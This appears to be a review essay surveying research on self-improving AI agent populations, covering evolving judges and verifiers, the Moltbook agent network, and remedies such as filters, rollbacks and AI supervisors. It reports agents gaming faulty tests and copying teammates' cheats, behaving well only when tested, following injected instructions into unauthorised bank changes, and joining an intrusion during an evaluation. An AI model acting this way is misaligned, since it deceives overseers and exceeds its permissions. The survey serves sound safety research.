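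*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent and its grader in alternate rounds, without reference answers. Both improved on four benchmarks. By default, the system uses a set of labelled examples to choose which version to keep and when to stop, but the results were comparable without them. However, the program that revises the agent and grader also searches the web for current good practice, so the system still receives new information from outside.

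*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a checking program from a task's instructions, then keeps that program fixed while the agent improves. On 30 tasks involving files, the number GLM-5.2 actually solved rose from 6 to 18. The checkers agreed with the benchmark's official ones on 113 of 122 new results. They also passed three wrong results. The system repaired its checkers in all three cases, but only after the official checkers had exposed the errors. According to the paper, a system without an official checker would need some other way to detect such errors.

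### Replacing the judge

One answer to such gaps is to use a judge that never changes, as the sealed audit does. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues against relying on this. It says that every test is a stand-in for what people want, and that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable. When the team trained models on software repairs, some passed the tests by finding the published fix online or by tampering with the tests. Hidden tests of the final program would not catch the copying, because the copied fix works. The team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the models worked. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%.

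If the judge has to change, there must be a way to decide whether the new one is better. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) base this decision on data that the agents cannot alter. Their system runs in stages called epochs. During each epoch, one fixed judge scores all the agents while possible successors develop alongside it. At the end, a successor takes over only if it does better than the current judge on a held-out set of cases with known answers, such as code changes that human maintainers accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, so that an agent can't keep an advantage it gained from a lenient judge.

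If every evaluator's measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy on the known cases, the replacement rule guarantees that a new evaluator is at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the old one. For example, if measurements are within three percentage points of the true values, a replacement can lower accuracy by at most six points. The guarantee applies only to the kind of case in the held-out set.

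On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. This suggests that a changing evaluator can help when it is checked against a fixed standard. The strongest competing system that Lin and colleagues tested was an adaptation of this one, but they had to replace its known answers with the agent's own observations to keep the comparison free of outside feedback. The adaptation's 33.7% result is therefore weak evidence about the original design.

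A reviewer of scientific papers that had developed under the fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues gave later reviewers credit for rejecting AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, regardless of the papers' quality. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and matched 80% of the known decisions, though it was less accurate overall than the lenient one. The correction worked, but people had to decide that the leniency was a fault and that removing it justified losing some accuracy.

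Changing the judge also makes progress harder to measure. If a population's safety score rises after an update, the agents may have become safer or the judge may have become more lenient. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of both the agents and the judge. Researchers can then score one saved agent with the old and new judges to see whether the judge has changed, and score the old and new agents with the same judge to see whether the agents have.

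### When a loop may run unattended

Saved versions are also central to a rule in Wang and Qi's *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (October 2026). Wang and Qi run a platform that automatically repairs customer-facing agents. Their rule lets a change go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how reliable the verifier is.

They measure *verifier strength* by comparing the verifier with a trusted reference. Let $a$ and $d$ be the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Strength is

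$$\sigma=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

A verifier's strength is 1 when all its judgments are correct, and Wang and Qi assign 0 to a verifier that always gives the same answer. In one test, a language model judged 80 attempts at airline service tasks. It made 30 correct approvals, 38 correct rejections, 4 wrong approvals and 8 wrong rejections, which gives a strength of 0.70.

A verifier can seem to work even when it has no strength. One of the platform's judges scored sets of training data for variety and was supposed to mark down any set dominated by a few tasks. In its normal configuration, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data. In 9 of the 37 configurations that Wang and Qi examined, the score did not respond to imbalance, and no error message appeared. As a low-effort test, they suggest deleting the information that the judge is meant to use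 and seeing whether the score changes. Replacing the judge's vague instruction with a numerical limit fixed the problem.

The second condition, *recoverability*, depends on how the platform would undo a bad change. Restoring a saved set of instructions returned an agent to its original behaviour, within normal variation. When Wang and Qi hid the old instructions and had a model write a replacement, the share of tasks on which the results matched the original agent's was about 16 percentage points lower. Such a replacement would also need approval from the same verifier that had approved the bad change.

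Undoing a change does not reverse the effects it had while it was live. Three changes altered the outcome of about 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, but the new successes and failures nearly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. A later repair does not help a customer who was wrongly refused a booking. In a population, other agents may also have copied the change before it is undone.

The evidence for the rule is strong on saved copies, but the experiment did not establish that weaker verifiers choose worse changes. They tended to in one set of tasks but not in another, and 20 test tasks were too few to settle the question. Wang and Qi also consider only ordinary mistakes, not misaligned agents. Within those limits the proposal is sensible. People would not need to approve every edit, but someone outside the system would still have to supply the trusted reference and repeat the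 measurement whenever the verifier's model or settings change.

### From performance to values

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether an agent got better at a task. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how a change can pass such a test and still make an agent more dangerous. In a simulated bank, an agent learned a new skill from harmless tasks, and a skill passed a performance check in all three independent runs. The agent's success rate rose from 74.1% to 83.7%. When Li and Zhu then hid malicious instructions in data the agent could read, the share of trials that ended in an unauthorised account change was 58.3% without the new skill and 68.5% with it.

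The skill's instruction to look through past transactions and files before acting is good advice for most tasks, but it also led the agent to read the attackers' text more often. Another learning method raised task success further, to 85.9%, with almost no increase in unauthorised changes, so the harm was avoidable. A test that measured only task success would not detect this difference in safety. It would also miss the problem with the personal assistants in the experiments by Das and colleagues, which finished more tasks after revising themselves but failed on safety more often.

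Designers can include safety in a sealed audit when they can state the rule. Li and Zhu could count unauthorised changes because a bank account has a definite state, which they could compare with what the customer had asked for. Such a test could run without people and stay hidden from the agents, but designers would need to check that it works. Before starting, Li and Zhu found that four of the 16 official checks in the benchmark they used were faulty. One accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong person, and another approved everything.

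Agents that can recognise a test are harder to audit. The Atari programs had no way to behave well only during an audit, but a language model may notice that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if agents can respond to signs of testing, good behaviour in any finite set of tests is compatible with more than one underlying set of values. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to show that such an agent can exist. The model complied fully when a prompt made the evaluation explicit, and less reliably when the prompt only implied it.

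If a well-behaved agent and one that behaves well only under test produce the same evidence, the distance between the two distributions of evidence is zero. Guo and colleagues' bound then implies that an evaluator's rates of wrongly rejecting the first agent and wrongly accepting the second add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. Hiding the test cases doesn't help unless it also hides the fact that a test is taking place. This result applies only when the evidence is the same, so tests remain useful for finding agents that misbehave during them. To do better than guessing when it applies, an evaluator needs tests that agents can't distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence about what happens inside the model.

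Values also lack a score that everyone accepts as the goal, like the one that made the Atari experiments so clear. A sealed audit of Breakout can be small because the game already defines success. For agents that invent new tools, a hidden test has the same limit as a frozen anchor. Internal checks can reasonably take over much of the work of finding changes that break known rules, especially if the system keeps its old versions, but they can't show that the rules are right. For example, someone outside the loop noticed that a reviewer was rating machine-written papers too highly, which the reviewer's own scores had not revealed.

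## Whether agents in a community correct or spread one another's errors

A mistake that an agent overlooks in its own work may be obvious to another agent. If so, a community could do much of its own checking by having members judge one another's work. But agents also learn from what they read, so they might spread mistakes faster than they correct them. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen in any closed community, and they take their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

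### The failures on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Its members are AI agents that write posts, comment, vote and form communities around topics. They typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. The owner sets the agent up and can give it instructions at any time. Otherwise the agent visits the site on a schedule, reads what is new and decides whether to reply.

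Wang and colleagues describe several threads in which the replies made matters worse. One agent announced a religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined and began writing its doctrine. An account named WinWard urged machines to "break the shackles" of human control, and the replies praised the post and called on others to join the cause. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan and called their contributions hypothetical analysis.

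When a post called on AIs to overthrow humanity, one agent replied several times with the same compliment about the post's "insightful architecture". Another agent proposed replacing English with a code of 256 logical symbols, and two others offered improvements.

Wang and colleagues attribute all of this to disagreement taking more effort than agreement. An agent that contradicts a post has to draw on knowledge from outside the conversation, while an agent that agrees can just continue along the same lines. They argue that, without people to correct them, agents will therefore settle on whatever keeps the conversation going, and they call the resulting loss of safety "a systematic inevitability".

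Some of the cases are weak evidence that anything failed. A religion about lobsters may be a shared joke, and repeating an irrelevant compliment does not help anyone overthrow humanity. Wang and colleagues also describe a thread as collusion because an agent posted an OpenAI access key as a joke and others joined in. But the same replies warned readers not to use the key and advised its owner to replace it, as agents correcting an error would.

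### Warnings, agreement and silence

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a keyword search to classify posts that 27,269 agents wrote on the site over nine days. They found 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile, a ratio of 21 to 1, while about nine posts in ten were neither. The Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers, or about one agent in 500. The ratio is rough because keyword searches can't recognise irony, but hostile posts would have to be many times more common than the search found to outnumber friendly ones.

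Zhang and colleagues found 15,915 apparent attempts to manipulate other agents or extract something from them. Almost a third relied on persuasion (social engineering). A typical example presented breaking safety rules as liberation. Among the replies to attack posts, 7.5% warned against the attack or reported it, 4.9% went along with it, and 17.0% discussed it as interesting philosophy. A compliant reply doesn't show that the agent went on to do anything harmful.

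In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found a similar sign of correction. About 18% of the posts they studied contained words that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run" or "must". These posts drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, although approving replies were more common overall. Their method also relied on keywords, so a reply containing "risky" counted as a caution whatever the agent meant. They could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

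Data from a longer period show almost no disagreement. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examines 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. An argument classifier found a conflict in only 0.01% of the exchanges it examined, and in about 65% the comment had no argumentative connection with what it answered. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote. The agents hardly used downvotes or arguments, which members of human forums use to push bad advice out of sight.

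Warnings could help other readers, but they often could not reach the agent they were meant for, because 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

### How much people directed

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a management researcher at Tsinghua University, asks how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent acting alone should post at regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps intervening should post irregularly. Li measures irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours have the same mean but give about 1.7.

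Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Six themes made the site famous, including machine consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None of the six began with an agent that clearly posted on a schedule.

The measure has a serious flaw. A security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and Li describes calculating the coefficient from all of an agent's posts. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour gap in the middle, would have a coefficient of about 1.09, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced because of the gap alone. The estimates also depend heavily on the method's details. Five days earlier, using a shorter period and a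 lower minimum number of posts, Li had put the two shares at 26.5% and 36.8%.

Li uses the shutdown to validate the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. But Li states in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous ones did. Li also had no sample of posts whose true authorship was known. Li cites the absurd humour of the Crustafarian founding post, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, as further evidence of a human author. But a language model could easily write such a joke.

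Even if Li's percentages are unreliable, people clearly had a large influence. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Li also cites the news site 404 Media, which found that anyone could post as any agent through the exposed database. Zhang and colleagues saw activity peak during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour.

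Li's best evidence comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of the total, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person's script ran all four. One of them, WinWard, wrote the post that Wang and colleagues use to show agents encouraging one another's radicalism, so that post appears to have come from a human-run spam campaign.

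The other three accounts wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. This weakens the finding that attack posts earned six times the score of other posts, which they take as a sign that the site's ranking promotes attacks. The scores may be a poor measure of what the agents approved of, since the top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent observed, and another post contained working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

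Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the site had "no bot farms", because nearly every account on the social network X that was linked to an agent controlled only one. But 98.8% of those X accounts still had the default picture, and the typical account had no followers. Somebody who wanted to run hundreds of agents could create hundreds of such accounts, so the evidence doesn't rule out the spam campaigns that Li and Zhang and colleagues describe.

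### Whether Moltbook was closed and improving itself

Moltbook does not meet Wang and colleagues' own definition of isolation, although they present it as a closed community. Their definition allows no information about human standards to enter after the start, but owners could tell their agents what to do at any time. The site's operators also reached nearly all the agents at once, through an instruction file that each agent downloaded and followed, eventually every 30 minutes.

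Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files with what the agents did next. After a new rule limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions newcomers took on their first day fell from 33 to 4. After another rule banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, the number of such posts fell by 83%. But posting of every kind fell almost as fast, and the share of posts about cryptocurrency only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. General advice, such as a request to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until the operators made it a step in the agents' checklist.

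There is also little sign that the agents were improving themselves. Reading a forum does not change a model's weights, so an agent could learn from Moltbook only through the notes it kept. Researchers disagree about whether the agents kept any from one visit to the next. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for the effects of learning in what agents wrote. They split each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether each batch resembled the most popular posts of the previous batch more than the least popular ones. It did so no more than when they shuffled the posts' scores at random. Agents' own posts also didn't become more like a post after they had commented on it.

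This is good evidence that agents did not generally drift towards popular opinions. It is weaker evidence about dangerous habits, because the method compares the overall meaning and wording of posts, and an agent could pick up one bad practice from another while still writing about the same subjects in the same style.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test that Wang and colleagues also used. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with the heaviest training. But training on the same amount of human writing from Reddit lowered it to 21.4%, and with the lightest training the Reddit version did slightly worse than the Moltbook one. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that agents' writing harms the models trained on it more than human writing does.

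Selected threads also can't show that a community is getting worse. If only one in 10,000 of the 137,485 posts that Zhang and colleagues collected were alarming, there would still be about 14 examples. To find a trend, researchers have to measure the same thing repeatedly, and the existing measurements don't support the idea that the community steadily got worse. Attacks made up about 20% of content on the second day and then settled at about 4%. Li found that hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% after it.

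One measure, the average sentiment of posts, did get worse, falling from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. But the site grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000 within a week, so gloomier or more commercial newcomers could explain the fall without any agent having changed. The Moltbook cases show that agents sometimes go along with a bad idea, but not that contact with other agents made them more likely to do so.

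### Cheating in teams

An experiment can settle that question by controlling what each agent reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 such experiments from November 2026, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna did most of the work. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once in each round.)

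Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. If the task were to add two numbers, the test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test cases. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent might add a line that returned 5 whenever both inputs were 2.

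Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Giving lone agents this sentence raised their cheating rate to 44%, and removing it from the team instructions lowered the rate among agents with an empty record to 6%.

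Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison is confounded because some problems are easier to cheat on, and a cheat was more likely to appear in the record for those problems. Vaid's later experiments avoid this confound by planting the cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rate more than tripled, to 58% from 17%.

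One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never followed its teammates and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Related models may behave differently. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### An example and a permission

An agent that sees a cheat in the record gets both a method that works and a hint that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated the two by keeping the kind of cheat the same and changing what surrounded it. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna.

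| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat, with no labels and no sentence | 64% |
| A cheat and labels, but no sentence | 81% |
| A cheat and the sentence, but no labels | 88% |
| A cheat, the sentence and an "accepted" label | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
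| A cheat that had gone through an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. But an example of cheating with no sign of approval raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, and adding approval raised it to 96%. By these figures, the example alone accounts for more than half of the rise, although Vaid emphasises the approval, which agents often mentioned in their written reasoning.

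This would explain why rejecting a cheat had only a limited effect. Most agents still copied a cheat from a record that marked it as rejected. Even a reviewer that catches nearly every cheat doesn't guarantee an honest team. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. It is hard to tell how many would have cheated anyway, because the rate among agents with an empty record ranged from 0% to 44% across the experiments.

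The habit could also carry over to new work. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation but with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on agents still seeing the earlier conversation. All the models had fixed weights, and Vaid leaves open what would happen if an accepted cheat entered a permanent memory or the data for further training, both of which are normal parts of a self-improving population.

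### Warnings from honest agents

Agents can also correct one another if they do so early enough. When the record showed an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That number fell to 18 when an honest agent posted a message in the team chat pointing out the faulty test and the rule. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and only 2 after two warnings.

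Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. The warning's placement also mattered. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

Vaid arranged for the honest agents to send these warnings, so the experiments show that agents respond to warnings but not how often they would send them on their own. Other evidence suggests that some would. According to Vaid, Paglieri and colleagues saw agents report a cheat to their group, but the agents had no tools to stop the cheat from spreading.

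Agents on Moltbook showed no sign of following popular posts, while agents in Vaid's teams readily copied one another. The most likely reason is that a teammate's code solved the problem the agent was working on, whereas a post about consciousness or cryptocurrency seldom helps an agent with its next task. If so, errors will spread most easily among agents that share a task and a standard of success, as members of a self-improving population usually do.

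### Larger networks

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether the system had accepted it. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from the honest agents held that share to 12%.

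The planted cheater can't have started all of this cheating. A network had 191 agents besides the planted ones, so 11% is about 21 agents, and at that point only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code. The rest must have begun cheating for other reasons. Seeing honest work fail may have been one of them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

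On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from one programming problem. If the comparison between 44% and 2% includes the second problem, part of the gap comes from the difference between the problems, not from the influence of neighbours. The experiments with small teams used more problems and more models, so they are better evidence that agents copy one another's cheating.

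In a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, agents also took up a shared aim that nobody had approved. Lo and Zhao recount that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

### Who should see whose work

In many systems, agents can read a piece of work as soon as another agent submits it, and a judge decides later whether to keep it. Vaid's results suggest that the judge should decide first. An update rule that rejects a bad change protects the agent that proposed it, but other agents may already have learned the method from the rejected version. Refusing to work with the cheat, as Chassang's farms refuse to trade, would also come too late.

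Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. This would prevent a faulty visible test from granting permission by mistake. Rejected work would still be there as an example, so designers might also keep it out of the shared record. Vaid points out that nobody has yet tested whether this stops errors from spreading. It could also do some harm, because agents that can't see one another's failures may repeat them.

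Designers could also limit how many agents read the same work. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents when most of an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, and 34% when the links were random. A lower figure for tightly knit groups makes sense, because a cheat there keeps reaching agents that have already seen it, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference.

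All such limits also hold back good ideas, which spread through the same channels as bad ones. The coding agents of Weng and colleagues, for example, did much better when they pooled their experience. A sensible compromise would be to let agents freely share whatever has passed a test they cannot see, and to hold back the rest until someone has checked it. The agents could then find and spread many of the improvements themselves, but they would still depend on a judge they cannot influence.

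## Filters, resets and supervisors placed around the loop

A judge that agents cannot influence might still work if it checks only some of what they do. Wang and colleagues propose four remedies that are limited additions to the loop: filtering training data, returning to an earlier safe version, injecting variety, and deleting memories. They tested none of these remedies and hedge most of the benefits they expect. Some of the remedies would not end the isolation, because designers can save a checkpoint or raise the agents' sampling temperature (the randomness of their outputs) without further input from outside.

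### Filtering the training data

The filter removes unsafe or false material from the agents' interactions before the agents learn from it in their next update. It can use fixed rules, such as keyword lists and checks against a knowledge base, which are cheap to run but miss any danger nobody wrote a rule for. Human reviewers catch subtler problems, but they are slow and expensive. If they read 1% of the data, a harmful example has a 99% chance of going unread.

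Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what a filter does over many rounds. Suppose a model is trying to learn a single number whose true value is 10. Its current estimate is 8, and it generates data by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier accepts values from 7 to 11, a range centred on 9. The filter cuts off more of the model's low values than its high ones, so the accepted values average 8.28, which becomes the next estimate. With plenty of data in each round, the estimates run

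$$8\to 8.28\to 8.47\to 8.60\to 8.69\to\cdots\to 9.$$

The error falls from 2 to 1 and then stops. The model never reaches the right answer, 10, even though the verifier would always accept it. A model that started at 10 would get worse, moving to 9.72, then 9.53 and eventually 9. If the model started at 11, its error would drop from 1 to about 0.2 in the first round and 0.16 in the second, then climb back to 1.

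Yi and colleagues prove the general result for linear regression. As the amount of verified data per round grows, the model converges on the centre of the verifier's accepted region, which they call its *knowledge center*. The early gains come from discarding random errors, but the verifier alone determines where the model ends up, and the influence of the original real data fades. A stricter verifier only speeds up convergence. If the accepted range were 8 to 10, a model starting at 8 would reach 8.72 after the first round but would still end at 9.

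The accepted range also needs both an upper and a lower limit. If the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate eventually reaches arbitrarily low values. Similarly, a safety filter that removes harmful answers but not needless refusals might slowly push a population towards refusing everything.

In one experiment, an image generator started from 500 real handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its best score on a measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. But the strongest verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so its ratings gave the generator outside information. With weaker verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or began to decline.

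A filter can prevent collapse without preserving alignment. If its criteria for acceptable conduct are slightly wrong, a population that starts out better aligned than the filter will drift towards the filter's error.

Even an unbiased filter can be too strict, as Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Their verifier measures the true error of each answer and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. In the example above, such a verifier might accept only values between 9.5 and 10.5. About 6% of the model's answers would pass, with an average of 9.85, so a single round would remove most of the error. If the model's noise were half as large, only about one answer in 740 would pass. The verifier can select an unusually good answer only if the model produces one, so a moderate amount of randomness helps.

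When there are many kinds of question and little noise, a strict verifier mostly passes answers to questions the model already handles well, so the model learns little from them. Too much noise is also harmful. When Sheen and Zhou trained a model to predict people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, its error was lowest at intermediate levels of strictness and noise.

Developers often save computation by retraining only some of a model's parameters. Errors in the frozen parameters remain and affect which answers pass the filter. When all the parameters can change and the threshold is small compared with the noise, each round shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor until it reaches a minimum set by sampling error.

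### Returning to a checkpoint

The second remedy deals with gradual drift. The system periodically compares its agents with the original model. If they have drifted too far, it partly resets them or restores the last version that passed a safety check.

Wang and colleagues suggest measuring drift as the divergence from human safety standards, which nobody can calculate. A system would instead have to measure the distance from its original model, which grows with useful learning as well as with harm. The changes from learning to write better code could easily hide a small fall in the share of safe outputs. A limit tight enough to catch that fall would also discard the coding progress.

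Restoring an old version does not always work either. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback in embodied agents, such as robots, when conditions changed after an upgrade. About 80% of the rollbacks succeeded. Unsafe behaviour stayed low afterwards, but task performance recovered only partly.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found much more evidence on blocking bad changes and containing them locally than on removing their later effects. While one success is enough to show that an attack is possible, a successful recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could return. In a population, these places include other agents' memories, from which a restored agent could relearn the same trick.

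### Adding variety or outside data

The third remedy is meant to stop a population from repeating an ever smaller set of outputs. One way is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. This would help preserve a rare refusal, but it would spread a rare password leak just as effectively. Suppose a model gives a safe output 99% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, and the unsafe share rises to about 9%.

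The other way is to mix in a small percentage of real-world data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects capability. In its system, R-Few, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. The question writer sees up to five human examples at a time, and the solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions. The human examples come from a collection of 232,000 questions mined from the web.

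| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Average score on nine reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| Self-play without human examples (R-Zero) | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the collection | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the collection | 56.7 |
| A separate model trained on the whole collection | 56.0 |

A little human data helps a lot here, though with a smaller model R-Few performed much worse than the model trained on all of the data. The examples come from a fixed pool, so designers could install it at the start and then seal the system. Yu and colleagues did not measure safety, and there is no reason to expect reasoning questions to teach agents what people forbid.

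### Forgetting

The last remedy removes accumulated knowledge. Agents could delete their oldest memories or slightly weaken the learning stored in their weights. More selectively, the system could scan their memories for false or unsafe content. A test by Shao and colleagues provides some support for this remedy. Agents with records of past tasks took unsafe shortcuts that had worked before, while the same models without memory never acted unsafely.

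But forgetting can remove useful memories. In *Let Them Sleep* (2026), a smaller, curated memory beat a larger one in all three settings tested. In one long conversation, however, the method deleted 43% of the agent's memories, and the agent's score ended 19.5 points below the baseline. The method treated any memory involved in a failure as its cause, even when the task failed simply because it was hard. This could also make an agent less safe. A refusal usually counts as an unfinished task, so a system that keeps only the memories that helped finish tasks might delete its refusals first.

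*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that after a safety-critical memory disappears, later generations have no record of the constraint, so it stays lost unless somebody reintroduces it from outside. Deleting the oldest memories is particularly risky because they may include the developers' original instructions. Deletion may also be incomplete. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark in which users ask agents to delete specific information, found that the deleted information could still be retrieved.

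### A language model as supervisor

In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more active outside element, a separate language model that comments on each stage of self-training. This supervisor can review the proposed task, the agent's plan, its reasoning, its output, and the result of running its code. It points out errors, risks and wasted effort but does not supply correct answers. A summary of its comments is added to the agents' instructions for the next steps. The supervisor cannot veto weight changes, and the rewards still come from the original loop.

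Shi and colleagues added ANCHOR to Absolute Zero, the loop in which a model sets itself coding problems. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got harmful answers from the models, and how the supervisor changed the models' average coding and mathematics scores.

| Model | Attack success before training | Absolute Zero alone | With ANCHOR | Coding, alone → with ANCHOR | Mathematics, alone → with ANCHOR |
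|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 51.5 → 52.3 | 26.5 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 46.8 → 46.1 | 41.5 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 59.5 → 61.0 | 39.1 → 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 64.8 → 65.1 | 43.0 → 43.4 |

On average, Absolute Zero alone raised attack success by 3.0 percentage points, and the supervisor removed 2.2 of those points with little loss of capability. A fixed prompt containing safety rules, with no feedback, removed only 0.7. The protection was uneven, and the smallest model was still much easier to attack than before it began training itself.

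ANCHOR also helped three of the four models resist unsafe shortcuts suggested by memory. Coder-7B's resistance rate rose from 53.7% to 61.0%. But all the reported rates are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably had only 41 cases, and this gain would amount to three of them. On the same test, an 8-billion-parameter model in another loop, R-Zero, improved much more, from 34.1% to 73.2%.

The supervisor provided most of its benefit by reviewing only 30–40% of the opportunities, and larger supervisors brought only modest further gains. Its comments on the results of running the code mattered most, and without them performance fell by an average of 14.3% across the five measures of capability and safety. Much of ANCHOR's value may therefore come from summarising feedback the loop already had, and only part from the supervisor's own judgement of what is safe.

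### Whether an AI supervisor is external

ANCHOR's supervisor is external in the sense that the agents cannot rewrite it. It also applies safety standards that Absolute Zero's rewards leave out, so the loop is isolated only if the supervisor counts as part of the system. But the supervisor never changes, so it has the same trouble with new situations as a frozen anchor.

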